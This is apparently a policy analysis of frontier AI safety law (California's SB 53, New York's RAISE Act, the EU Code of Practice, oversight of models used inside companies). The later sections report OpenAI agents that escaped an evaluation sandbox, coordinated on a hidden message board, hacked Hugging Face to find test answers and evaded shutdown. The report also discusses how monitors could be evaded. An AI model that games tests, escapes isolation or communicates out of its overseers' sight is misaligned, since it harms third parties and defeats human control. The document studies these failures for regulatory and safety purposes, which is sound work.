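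Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive as saying it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless.

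In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the revision reinforced what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports part of that claim, with sections on regular risk reports, external reviewers and a safety roadmap. In effect, the company replaced a rule about its conduct with rules about what it would explain. The version history on Anthropic's website shows three further versions by the end of May.

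The episode shows how easily a company could make a comparable change to a framework that SB 53 covers, although it is not evidence that SB 53 failed, because Anthropic describes this policy as voluntary. The law lets a developer rewrite its framework for any reason if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expected to break a promise with its next model could remove the promise first, and might release the model before the public learned of the change. Publishing the change would still expose the company to the kind of criticism Anthropic received.

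Anthropic's explanation is also an argument for common rules. If a company backs out of a commitment to pause because its rivals would continue, a requirement that applied to all of them would at least remove that reason.

### The EU Code step by step

The binding law in Europe is the AI Act. It uses the term "systemic risk" for, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission released in July 2025, turns these very general duties into a procedure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls the chapter the clearest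 account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs it to start with a framework that describes and justifies its risk tiers and outlines the mitigations needed at each one. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer keeps the unredacted version in its own files.

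OpenAI's public document is only a summary for EU purposes, so the full version may list the mitigations for each tier. If it does, European regulators could check the company's conduct against commitments that Californians have not seen.

If Juniper's developer signed the Code, its next task would be to identify risks. It would list them based on broad types of harm, such as threats to public safety or fundamental rights, and on what it knew about Juniper and similar models. The list would always include the same four risks that OpenAI's framework covers. For each risk, the developer would write scenarios of how the harm could happen. A cyber scenario might involve a criminal group using Juniper to attack a hospital network.

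The developer then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, for example by reviewing the literature, studying past incidents or checking its training data for signs of tampering. It evaluates Juniper, models how the scenario would unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also uses results from monitoring after release. The Code calls for lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points the developer sets in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation.

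The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with the criteria and tiers in its framework. In METR's (2025) example framework, which combines the requirements of the Code and SB 53, staff weigh the measured level of risk against the evidence that the mitigations work. Even if Juniper had reached the second cyber tier, the remaining risk might be acceptable if its safeguards were strong enough.

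If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds mitigations and repeats the assessment from the beginning. Mitigations can be safety measures, such as filters and refusal training, or security measures that make the model harder to steal. Repeating the assessment prevents a company from simply assuming that a new filter solved the problem.

According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to deciding "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using the model based on whether its risks are acceptable. The commitment therefore covers some decisions made before release, including decisions about use. SB 53 has no equivalent to this commitment.

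The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for all this work, from the staff who manage a particular risk to the board that oversees them. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Clear assignments matter most when a product team wants to launch and a safety team objects, because someone then has to take responsibility for the decision.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, documenting its assessment and the measures it took. The developer must update the report if the grounds for accepting the risk weaken. At least once a year after release, it must also assess the framework itself, which includes listing and explaining every departure from it. SB 53 also requires an annual review, but does not require companies to search for their own breaches.

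The Code leaves the hardest choices, such as where to set the risk tiers, to the company. A company that set its tiers too high could complete every step and still release a dangerous model. But it has to justify its criteria in writing to a regulator, and its framework has to be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. That standard should rise as the field improves, without new legislation. It is also vague, and companies will disagree with the AI Office about what it requires.

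### Who signed and what is binding

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft committed to signing in July 2025 and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission says in guidance on its enforcement powers that most relevant companies have signed.

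Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code is not law. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default and most straightforward way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Meta has the same Article 55 duties as the signatories but has to show by other means that it meets them. The Code's opening objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signatories do not get immunity. In practice, the Code gives the AI Office a detailed description of what a diligent company does, which it can compare with the conduct of both signatories and non-signatories.

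The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request documents, demand access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, while SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation.

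The European Commission has mostly asked questions so far. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and uses its formal powers when those fall short. The first formal requests went out on August 24, with additional questions about Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

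The Commission's tone then hardened after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. On September 11, a spokesman told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches models that are still in testing.

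In November the Commission asked both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. SB 53 gives California's officials no express power to ask such questions about internal process. It is not yet known whether the answers will lead to changes. Up to late November, the publicly reported enforcement consisted of requests for information, with no fines or recalls.

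### Why regulate planning at all

SB 53's framework duty and the EU Code are both examples of what Coglianese and Lazer named management-based regulation. Their paper, *Management-Based Regulation*, divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and producing results, and classifies regulation by the stage at which the government intervenes. Technology standards govern how the firm acts, performance standards govern the results, and management-based regulation governs the planning.

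Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to suit industries where firms differ so much that a single technical rule would fit few of them, and where regulators cannot easily measure the result they care about. Food processing is one of their main examples. A cannery and a juice plant face different hazards, and an inspector cannot test every item for bacteria, so US regulators require each plant to work out where contamination could enter, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records.

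Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement. Variety among firms is a weaker reason, since only a handful of companies develop frontier models and the models they train are broadly similar. But the technology changes over time, which gives regulators a similar reason not to write the methods into law.

The paper also acknowledges the weakness of the approach. A firm knows far more about its operations than the government does, so officials may struggle to tell a thorough plan from a superficial one. This matters more when safety conflicts with profit. A food company has its own reasons to plan well because it loses customers if it poisons them, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers.

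Regulators can specify what a company's plan must contain, require the company to carry it out, or review it themselves. Massachusetts's toxic chemicals law did relatively little of this. It made plants prepare plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but let them decide whether to carry out those plans. SB 53 requires companies to carry out their plans, but it leaves most of the contents to them and provides for no official review. The EU Code goes furthest, because it specifies the stages of the safety process and gives the AI Office the documents.

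### Do process duties produce only paperwork?

Critics of process duties object that a company can hold the meetings, fill in the forms and carry on as before. This has happened. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the Associated Press found that BP's official response plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the local wildlife and named a dead scientist as an expert to consult. Federal regulators had approved the plan, although anyone who read it carefully would have noticed the errors.

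The best quantitative test is Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws requiring manufacturers to plan how they would prevent pollution. Bennear followed about 31,000 plants through the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which manufacturers report the chemicals they release, and compared how releases changed in states with and without these laws. Plants subject to the laws cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others and were more likely to adopt methods that prevented pollution at its source, which suggests that the laws produced more than paperwork. Bennear could detect the benefit for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

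This is evidence against the strong version of the objection, although plants report their own releases and the study counted pounds of chemicals without adjusting for toxicity. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from the rest in ways the comparison missed. Even so, the effect is large for laws that mainly required a plan.

This benefit may not carry over to AI. Toxic chemicals cost money to buy and to dispose of, so a plant manager forced to look for waste would often find savings. The benefit may have faded because the cheap improvements ran out. AI developers have fewer such savings to discover. Stronger safeguards against weapons misuse take staff and computing power, may delay a release, and sometimes block legitimate customers. A required assessment might still reveal problems that a company wants to fix for its own sake, such as a coding agent that deletes files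 or leaks passwords, but it would do less to make the company act on a remote danger to strangers. On the other hand, companies release new models every few months, so assessments are unlikely to run out of new problems to find after six years.

The evidence therefore supports requiring companies to plan, but it gives less reason to expect that planning alone will make them accept large costs. Getting them to do so also requires that someone outside the company can see whether an assessment ever changed a decision. Useful signs would include a delayed release, a filter rebuilt after a failed test, or a tier raised and later lowered with a written explanation. The EU Code's model reports and annual search for breaches produce much of this information, but SB 53's published summaries don't have to include it.

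The AI Office will need enough staff to read what it receives. Earlier in 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In November, several civil society groups and researchers warned EU leaders in an open letter, described in Uuk's newsletter, that the strictest duties still depended on what companies declared about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

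## Oversight of models used inside the company

Many duties in frontier AI laws take effect when a developer releases a model. Release is a convenient trigger because it is public. But a developer can use a model internally long before selling it, and may never sell it.

### Why release comes too late

Developers already depend on their models for much of their own work. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. They also cite OpenAI's goal of building "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its staff had widely used a new model, Mythos Preview, in the later stages of its development. The company also reported that the model had raised staff productivity about fourfold on average.

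A model that does this work affects future products. Suppose the developer of Juniper, the imaginary model from earlier sections, uses it to design experiments and write training code for a successor. A flaw that Juniper introduces could reach the successor's customers even if the developer never releases Juniper. Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal deployment as upstream of release.

A model used inside the company may also never have a formal launch. An engineer might try Juniper on one bug in March, and by June a whole team might depend on it, without anyone having decided to deploy it. Rules that call for an assessment before deployment depend on somebody making that decision.

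Regulators of some other dangerous technologies begin oversight before a product is finished. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

Release still matters because it exposes a model to huge numbers of strangers, some of them malicious, whereas a company knows who its employees are. A developer also has its own reasons to stop an agent from damaging its code. Those reasons are weaker when the harm would fall on outsiders or appear only in a later model, so internal use needs its own trigger for oversight.

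### What an in-house model can reach

Customers use a model through an interface that limits and logs what they do, but employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, change the tools it connects to, or let it write to experimental code. Some employees work with helpful-only versions. One system may also direct several others with little human supervision. Kwon and Casper warn that such a combination can behave in ways that none of its parts would alone.

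This access creates several routes to harm before any customer sees the model. A misaligned or compromised model could plant flaws in code or training data, or skew the results of safety research so that the company trusts a safeguard that does not work. An in-house model may also be more capable than anything on the market, which makes it a target for theft by foreign governments, yet protections such as cutting it off from the internet cost money and slow researchers down. A small group of insiders could also misuse a powerful model without outsiders being able to notice.

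Other harms would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that studies users' emotional responses and social connections in order to hold their attention.

Most of these are arguments about what could happen. The July 2026 incident arose in testing, not in staff use. Charnock and colleagues do cite one experimental result that makes the worry about training data more credible. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that language models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data.

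### Which internal uses the laws cover

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws of 2025, the first of which is unclear scope. In California, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays in-house does not need a public transparency report. Other clauses of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) do apply to in-house models. They require a large developer's framework to cover how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Section 22757.12(a)(4) also requires the framework to cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

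Kwon and Casper object that the law does not define "extensively". A company could count users, hours, or the tasks that depend on the model, and pick whichever measure postpones the review longest. The problem is real but narrower than they suggest, because the word appears only in the clause about reviews. The duties to cover internal risk in the framework and to send summaries to the state have no such threshold.

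New York uses nearly the same wording but adds a geographic limit. Section 1425 of the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". If engineers in San Francisco trained and used Juniper on servers in Texas, the law might not apply, though it might once a colleague in Manhattan logged in.

EU law is harder to interpret. The AI Act's definition of general-purpose models in Article 3(63), which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Taken alone, that would exempt much internal use. Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect the Act to cover most in-house models that do operational work. They rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage under which a company that builds its model into an AI system and puts that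 system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Article 3(11) treats supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, and an in-house coding agent seems to fit that description.

This reading is plausible but untested, and it is hardest to apply to AI research. If Juniper helps build its successor, it is both a working system and part of a development project. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) does not cover commercial model-building. But the exclusion in Article 3(63) is not limited to scientific research, so a developer could still invoke it.

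Legislators could avoid some of this by basing duties on what a model does. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would have trouble checking the answers. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run an in-house model would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

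### Assessments that go out of date

Developers release models in distinct versions because customers need a product to behave consistently. Models used inside the company face less of that pressure, so staff can keep changing them and can copy them into variants that then develop separately. An assessment describes the model as it was on the day of the test, and the second gap Kwon and Casper identify is that laws do little to keep assessments current.

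California and New York rely mainly on scheduled reporting, and both expect summaries of risk from internal use every three months. A developer in California can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state, whereas in New York the supervising office has to agree to it.

Kwon and Casper treat each company's own test for when a changed model needs new disclosures as a second trigger, in addition to the regular schedule. This test has little effect on a purely in-house model. The disclosures are the transparency reports that accompany a release, so Juniper could change drastically inside the company without requiring one.

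The EU Code addresses gradual change more directly by requiring developers to update a model report when the grounds for accepting the risk weaken. Its examples of relevant changes include giving the model more tools or more computing power for answering. Juniper's developer would therefore have to reconsider its assessment if it gave the agent access to the training cluster. However, the company still judges whether a change is material.

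### What regulators do not know

The third gap is a lack of information. Outsiders can buy and test a released model, but officials can't ask about an in-house model unless they know it exists. For example, a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but a company that never released anything might not come to the department's attention.

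California keeps no register of the companies that SB 53 covers, but New York will require large developers to identify themselves. Section 1428 bars them from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file one. The statement identifies the company and its owners but not its models. Section 1429 lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, so it might, for example, ask each developer for a list of the models its staff use.

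In the EU, the AI Office receives each signatory's framework, but the much more detailed model report is due only when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that European regulators may see a company's policies and its eventual accidents, but little of what its in-house models can do. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if putting a model into service internally counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. How much the AI Office learns therefore depends on whether internal use counts, which is still unsettled.

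Employees can fill part of the gap by reporting dangers. SB 53 protects risk staff who do so, but the amended RAISE Act has no equivalent. An employee still has to recognise a problem and accept some career risk before anyone outside the company hears of it.

### California's confidential summaries

SB 53's periodic summaries are the most direct attempt by a US law to inform officials about internal use. The law requires every large frontier developer to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the secure portal for submitting the summaries. Smaller frontier developers do not have to file. SB 53's fines and its ban on misleading statements also apply to the summaries.

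Very few people will read these summaries, because the office must restrict them to personnel with "a specific need to know" and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's annual public report will cover only incidents, so Californians will not learn, even in aggregate, whether the summaries describe serious risks. The Act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries.

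It is also unclear who else in government may see the summaries of internal risk. Kwon and Casper write that California can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but the clause they cite names incident reports and employee reports, not the summaries. Legislators who want to know whether SB 53 needs strengthening may therefore have no clear way to get some of the most relevant evidence. New York drafted its version more carefully. Its office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment added the duty to file.

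Neither state specifies what a summary must contain, so a page about one superficial assessment might be enough. A developer that had run no assessment would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably be violating its own framework, which must address internal risk.

### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose what such reports should contain, dividing the information into four categories and listing examples of each. They also identify reasons companies might object.

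| Category | Example | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far in-house models surpass public ones, for instance at hacking | Outsiders learn of a jump in ability before a product reveals it | Competitors learn of a new model early and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | The share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Readers can judge how easily an error or sabotage could spread to the next model | The answer may expose proprietary methods, or embarrass a company that reviews little |
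| Safety mitigations | Whether staff have tried to get a model past its monitors, and how | Experts can judge whether the safeguards work and look for weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to evade the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits, such as letting a model alter its own weights | Outsiders can check whether the company has considered the most dangerous cases | A company may examine itself less closely to avoid having bad findings to report |

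The question about human review is among the most useful because its answer is a number. A company can claim "robust oversight" whatever it does, but a fall in expert review from 80 percent of changes to 20 percent would be hard to disguise. The number would still need context, since a reviewer who approves hundreds of changes a day may not be reading them. Charnock and colleagues also ask for the method of review.

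They want a report whenever a company's internal use of its models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a separate document to a section in a system card, because a system card covers one release and may omit internal work that did not contribute to that release.

### What companies reported in 2026

The documents that Charnock and colleagues cite from early 2026 cover these categories unevenly. Anthropic disclosed the most about capabilities. Before releasing Mythos Preview, it published detailed benchmark results and reported a large jump in the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave benchmark results for AI research or software engineering, but the companies were releasing those models, so readers could not tell from the scores whether staff already had a stronger one.

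The statements about usage were brief. Anthropic wrote that Mythos was "widely used internally", and OpenAI wrote that its researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. These statements confirm that the models did sensitive work, but do not indicate how long the models ran unsupervised or how often a person checked the results.

OpenAI has publicly described how it monitors its in-house coding agents for signs of misalignment. Anthropic committed in its safety roadmap to central logs that reveal concerning behaviour, though this is more a plan than current practice.

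Anthropic's most informative disclosure about governance was that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company. Because this describes a specific step taken with a particular model, outsiders can debate whether 24 hours was long enough. OpenAI described the teams that handle safety and security concerns and its policy for employees who want to raise them, but this information is spread across a system card, a product announcement, an article and a staff policy.

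Charnock and colleagues cite no company that publishes the share of pipeline changes that people review, or the share of computing power that goes to in-house models. Those figures would give outsiders some of the clearest evidence of how far a company has handed its research over to AI.

### Reports for regulators alone

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. A detailed description of a monitor could help someone defeat it, and news that one company had shifted its computing power towards automated research might push its rivals to do the same. Confidentiality can also make companies more candid about their failings. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets.

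Secrecy is worth accepting if the regulator gets more detail in return. SB 53 does not guarantee this, because its confidential summaries may contain very little detail. Kwon and Casper suggest building on the summaries by requiring the underlying test data and methods, and by developing the government's own capacity to assess systems.

The case for secrecy also depends on the information. A rival gains little from learning that Anthropic tested a model for 24 hours, but might gain a lot from learning the company's plans for the next training run. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a general public report alongside a detailed private one, and suggest that companies could produce the public version by redacting the summaries they already write for California. This seems better than SB 53's blanket confidentiality, which covers harmless facts as well as dangerous ones.

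Charnock and colleagues also believe that companies have little incentive to mislead, since regulators could later use a false report against them. This is too optimistic for internal use, where a falsehood may never be discovered. They concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, and they point to METR's 2026 assessment of in-house models at four companies as an example of how outsiders could check.

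California may eventually require checks of this kind. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that the state published in November 2026. They include mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, transparency about automated AI research, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. If the Legislature adopted the testing proposal, developers could no longer delay outside scrutiny by keeping a model in-house.

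## Missing safeguards in internal tests and the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during a capability evaluation in which OpenAI's models ran with fewer safeguards than any version available to customers. OpenAI had removed some because they would have interfered with the measurement, but others were missing even though the test could have run with them.

### What a capability test has to switch off

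METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment, found in companies' policies, to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. Refusals can hide those capabilities. Suppose an imaginary model, Juniper, could solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks if it attempted them all, but it refuses 90 and solves four of the other ten. Its developer might conclude that Juniper is bad at hacking and release it with light protections. Anyone who got around the refusals would then have a model far better at hacking than the developer had planned for.

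The July test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, so that it could estimate the models' maximum ability.

That reason applies only to the protections that stop a model from attempting the task. The table shows which safeguards could stay in place during a hacking test and what happened to each in July.

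| Safeguard | Would keeping it distort the score? | In the July test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Yes, because the model would decline tasks or a filter would block them | Reduced or switched off |
| Production instructions to stay within bounds | Possibly, if they also make the model timid inside the test | Absent |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not if it blocks only actions outside the test | Absent |
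| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | No, if the monitor only watches | Not running |
| Isolation from the internet | No, if testers supply the necessary software in advance | Present, but the agents got through |
| A person able to stop the run | No, though a false alarm could leave a run unfinished | On-call staff advised in June that stopping was unnecessary |

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. The test may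 therefore have gone unmonitored without anyone deciding that it should.

OpenAI's explanation also shifted. In July, the company wrote that it had intentionally left its newest deployment safeguards off because of the purpose of the test. By late August, it was saying that its failure to extend production safeguards to all internal evaluations had contributed to the incident.

OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. The company determines whether a model has reached it partly by running tests like ExploitGym, so the first dangerous run may take place before the requirement applies. A developer could prevent this by treating each new model as Critical until the results show otherwise, but this would make testing slower and more expensive.

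### Warnings from May to July

The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service inside the test environment to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: seeking rewards by unintended routes, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. The test encouraged agents to persist with tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

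Staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. OpenAI's August 26 technical report dates the first signs to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents with separate tasks left each other notes. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On June 27, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

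Late on July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that hosted the board. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, and agents had internet access again by July 8.

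Sabin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The June decision is more understandable than this conclusion suggests, because staff had asked the models to hack, so activity that looked like hacking may not have seemed alarming. But the responders had also found agents coordinating across runs that were supposed to be separate, which was not part of the test.

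The decision to resume in July is harder to defend. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen it in May and responders had described it in June. The company repaired the software and restarted the evaluations within two days. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, and restarting the evaluations put them back inside. The same response would have been reasonable against an outside intruder, who would have had to find a new way in. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the later break-in mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

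The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and announced it on July 16. Booth reports that the company had also gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

Another alert reached OpenAI on July 19, and this time responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs the same day. On July 20, nine days after the compromise began, they recognised the part OpenAI's models had played in it and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, although SB 53 did not require it to.

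Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reports that staff had stopped all work involving the main model's family by July 23, except for one little-used version, which they found and shut down on July 29. Even with good alarms, a company cannot stop a model quickly if it needs more than a week to find every running copy.

### OpenAI's comparison with its products

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. It compared the simple instructions it gives research models with the instructions and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from one of its products. In preliminary experiments, the product's instructions and harness could reduce this tendency to less than 1 percent of its original level.

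OpenAI also tested auto-review on records from the incident. Auto-review is a production system in which a second model checks actions that require elevated permissions. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

These results suggest that much of the danger came from the way OpenAI set up the test, and that inexpensive safeguards it already had might have prevented a lot of it. But the evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after the incident, on one narrow kind of task, already knowing what behaviour to look for. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the models' conduct separately, but the comparison is OpenAI's own. OpenAI's documents are also inconsistent about which product it used, with one passage naming Codex, its coding agent, and others naming ChatGPT.

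"Less than 1 percent of baseline" is also easy to misread as less than 1 percent of runs. If models had tried to break out in half of the baseline runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave an attempt in one in 200 runs. OpenAI reported the reduction but not the two underlying rates.

It also did not report how the production setup affected ExploitGym scores, which matters for future tests. If a model hacks its practice target just as well after being told to leave everything else alone, testers have no reason to omit that instruction. If its score falls sharply, they face a trade-off between the protection the instruction gives and measuring the model's full hacking ability, and they need to rely more on isolation and monitoring.

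Auto-review would also need some adapting. In the product, it can ask the user to confirm a risky action. A test that runs unattended over a weekend has no user to ask, so auto-review would have to block the action or call someone.

OpenAI says that if the version of its chain-of-thought monitors it was using by late August had been running in July, the security team would have received an alert more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company had used hindsight from the investigation to make the monitors in its review better at spotting this type of behaviour. If the deployed version shares those improvements, it would naturally do well on the same incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the run had continued after the June 27 alert, two weeks before the breach.

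### Why a hundredfold reduction may not be enough

Suppose one test run in every 1,000 leads to a harmful event, such as a break-in at another company. A developer that carries out 100,000 runs should expect 100 harmful events. If better instructions cut the rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, the developer should still expect one. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one event is then about 63 percent.

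The figures are hypothetical, but large numbers of runs are normal. OpenAI says its review after the incident covered millions of runs. At 10 million runs, the developer in the example would again expect 100 events, even with the better instructions. A company may therefore see no fewer incidents if it makes its models safer per run but runs them far more often.

The runs in July were not independent, either. Agents shared their findings, so one agent's success made further successes more likely. The example also counts events but ignores their severity. An escape stopped after five minutes usually does much less harm than one that continues for a week, so developers need safeguards that limit the damage from the escapes they fail to prevent.

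### The remedies and the September escape

OpenAI announced its first set of changes on August 18. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had already suspended some of its training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that the pause applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models intended for release, and that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold.

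The technical report followed with a longer plan, which includes a rule for the most severe alerts. Staff who receive one are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

A second escape soon tested several of these changes. On September 20, during a test of how well a model searches for information, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, called it the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had reported since the August changes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring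 raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, however, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. By November 18 it had published a fuller account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises that account. The table compares the August promises with what has happened since.

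| Change | What OpenAI promised in August | Evidence by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Independent barriers around each test environment and the wider network | Had a gap on September 20. OpenAI has since added restrictions |
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors on all training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools | Caught the September escape within 15 minutes |
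| 30-minute rule | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem | The September run continued for hours after a person acknowledged the alert |
| Shutdown tools | Software to find and stop runs across the company | Automatic shutdown failed in September. OpenAI has since built a new system |
| Authority | Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it | Two long pauses, but no published case of staff stopping a run on an ambiguous early sign |

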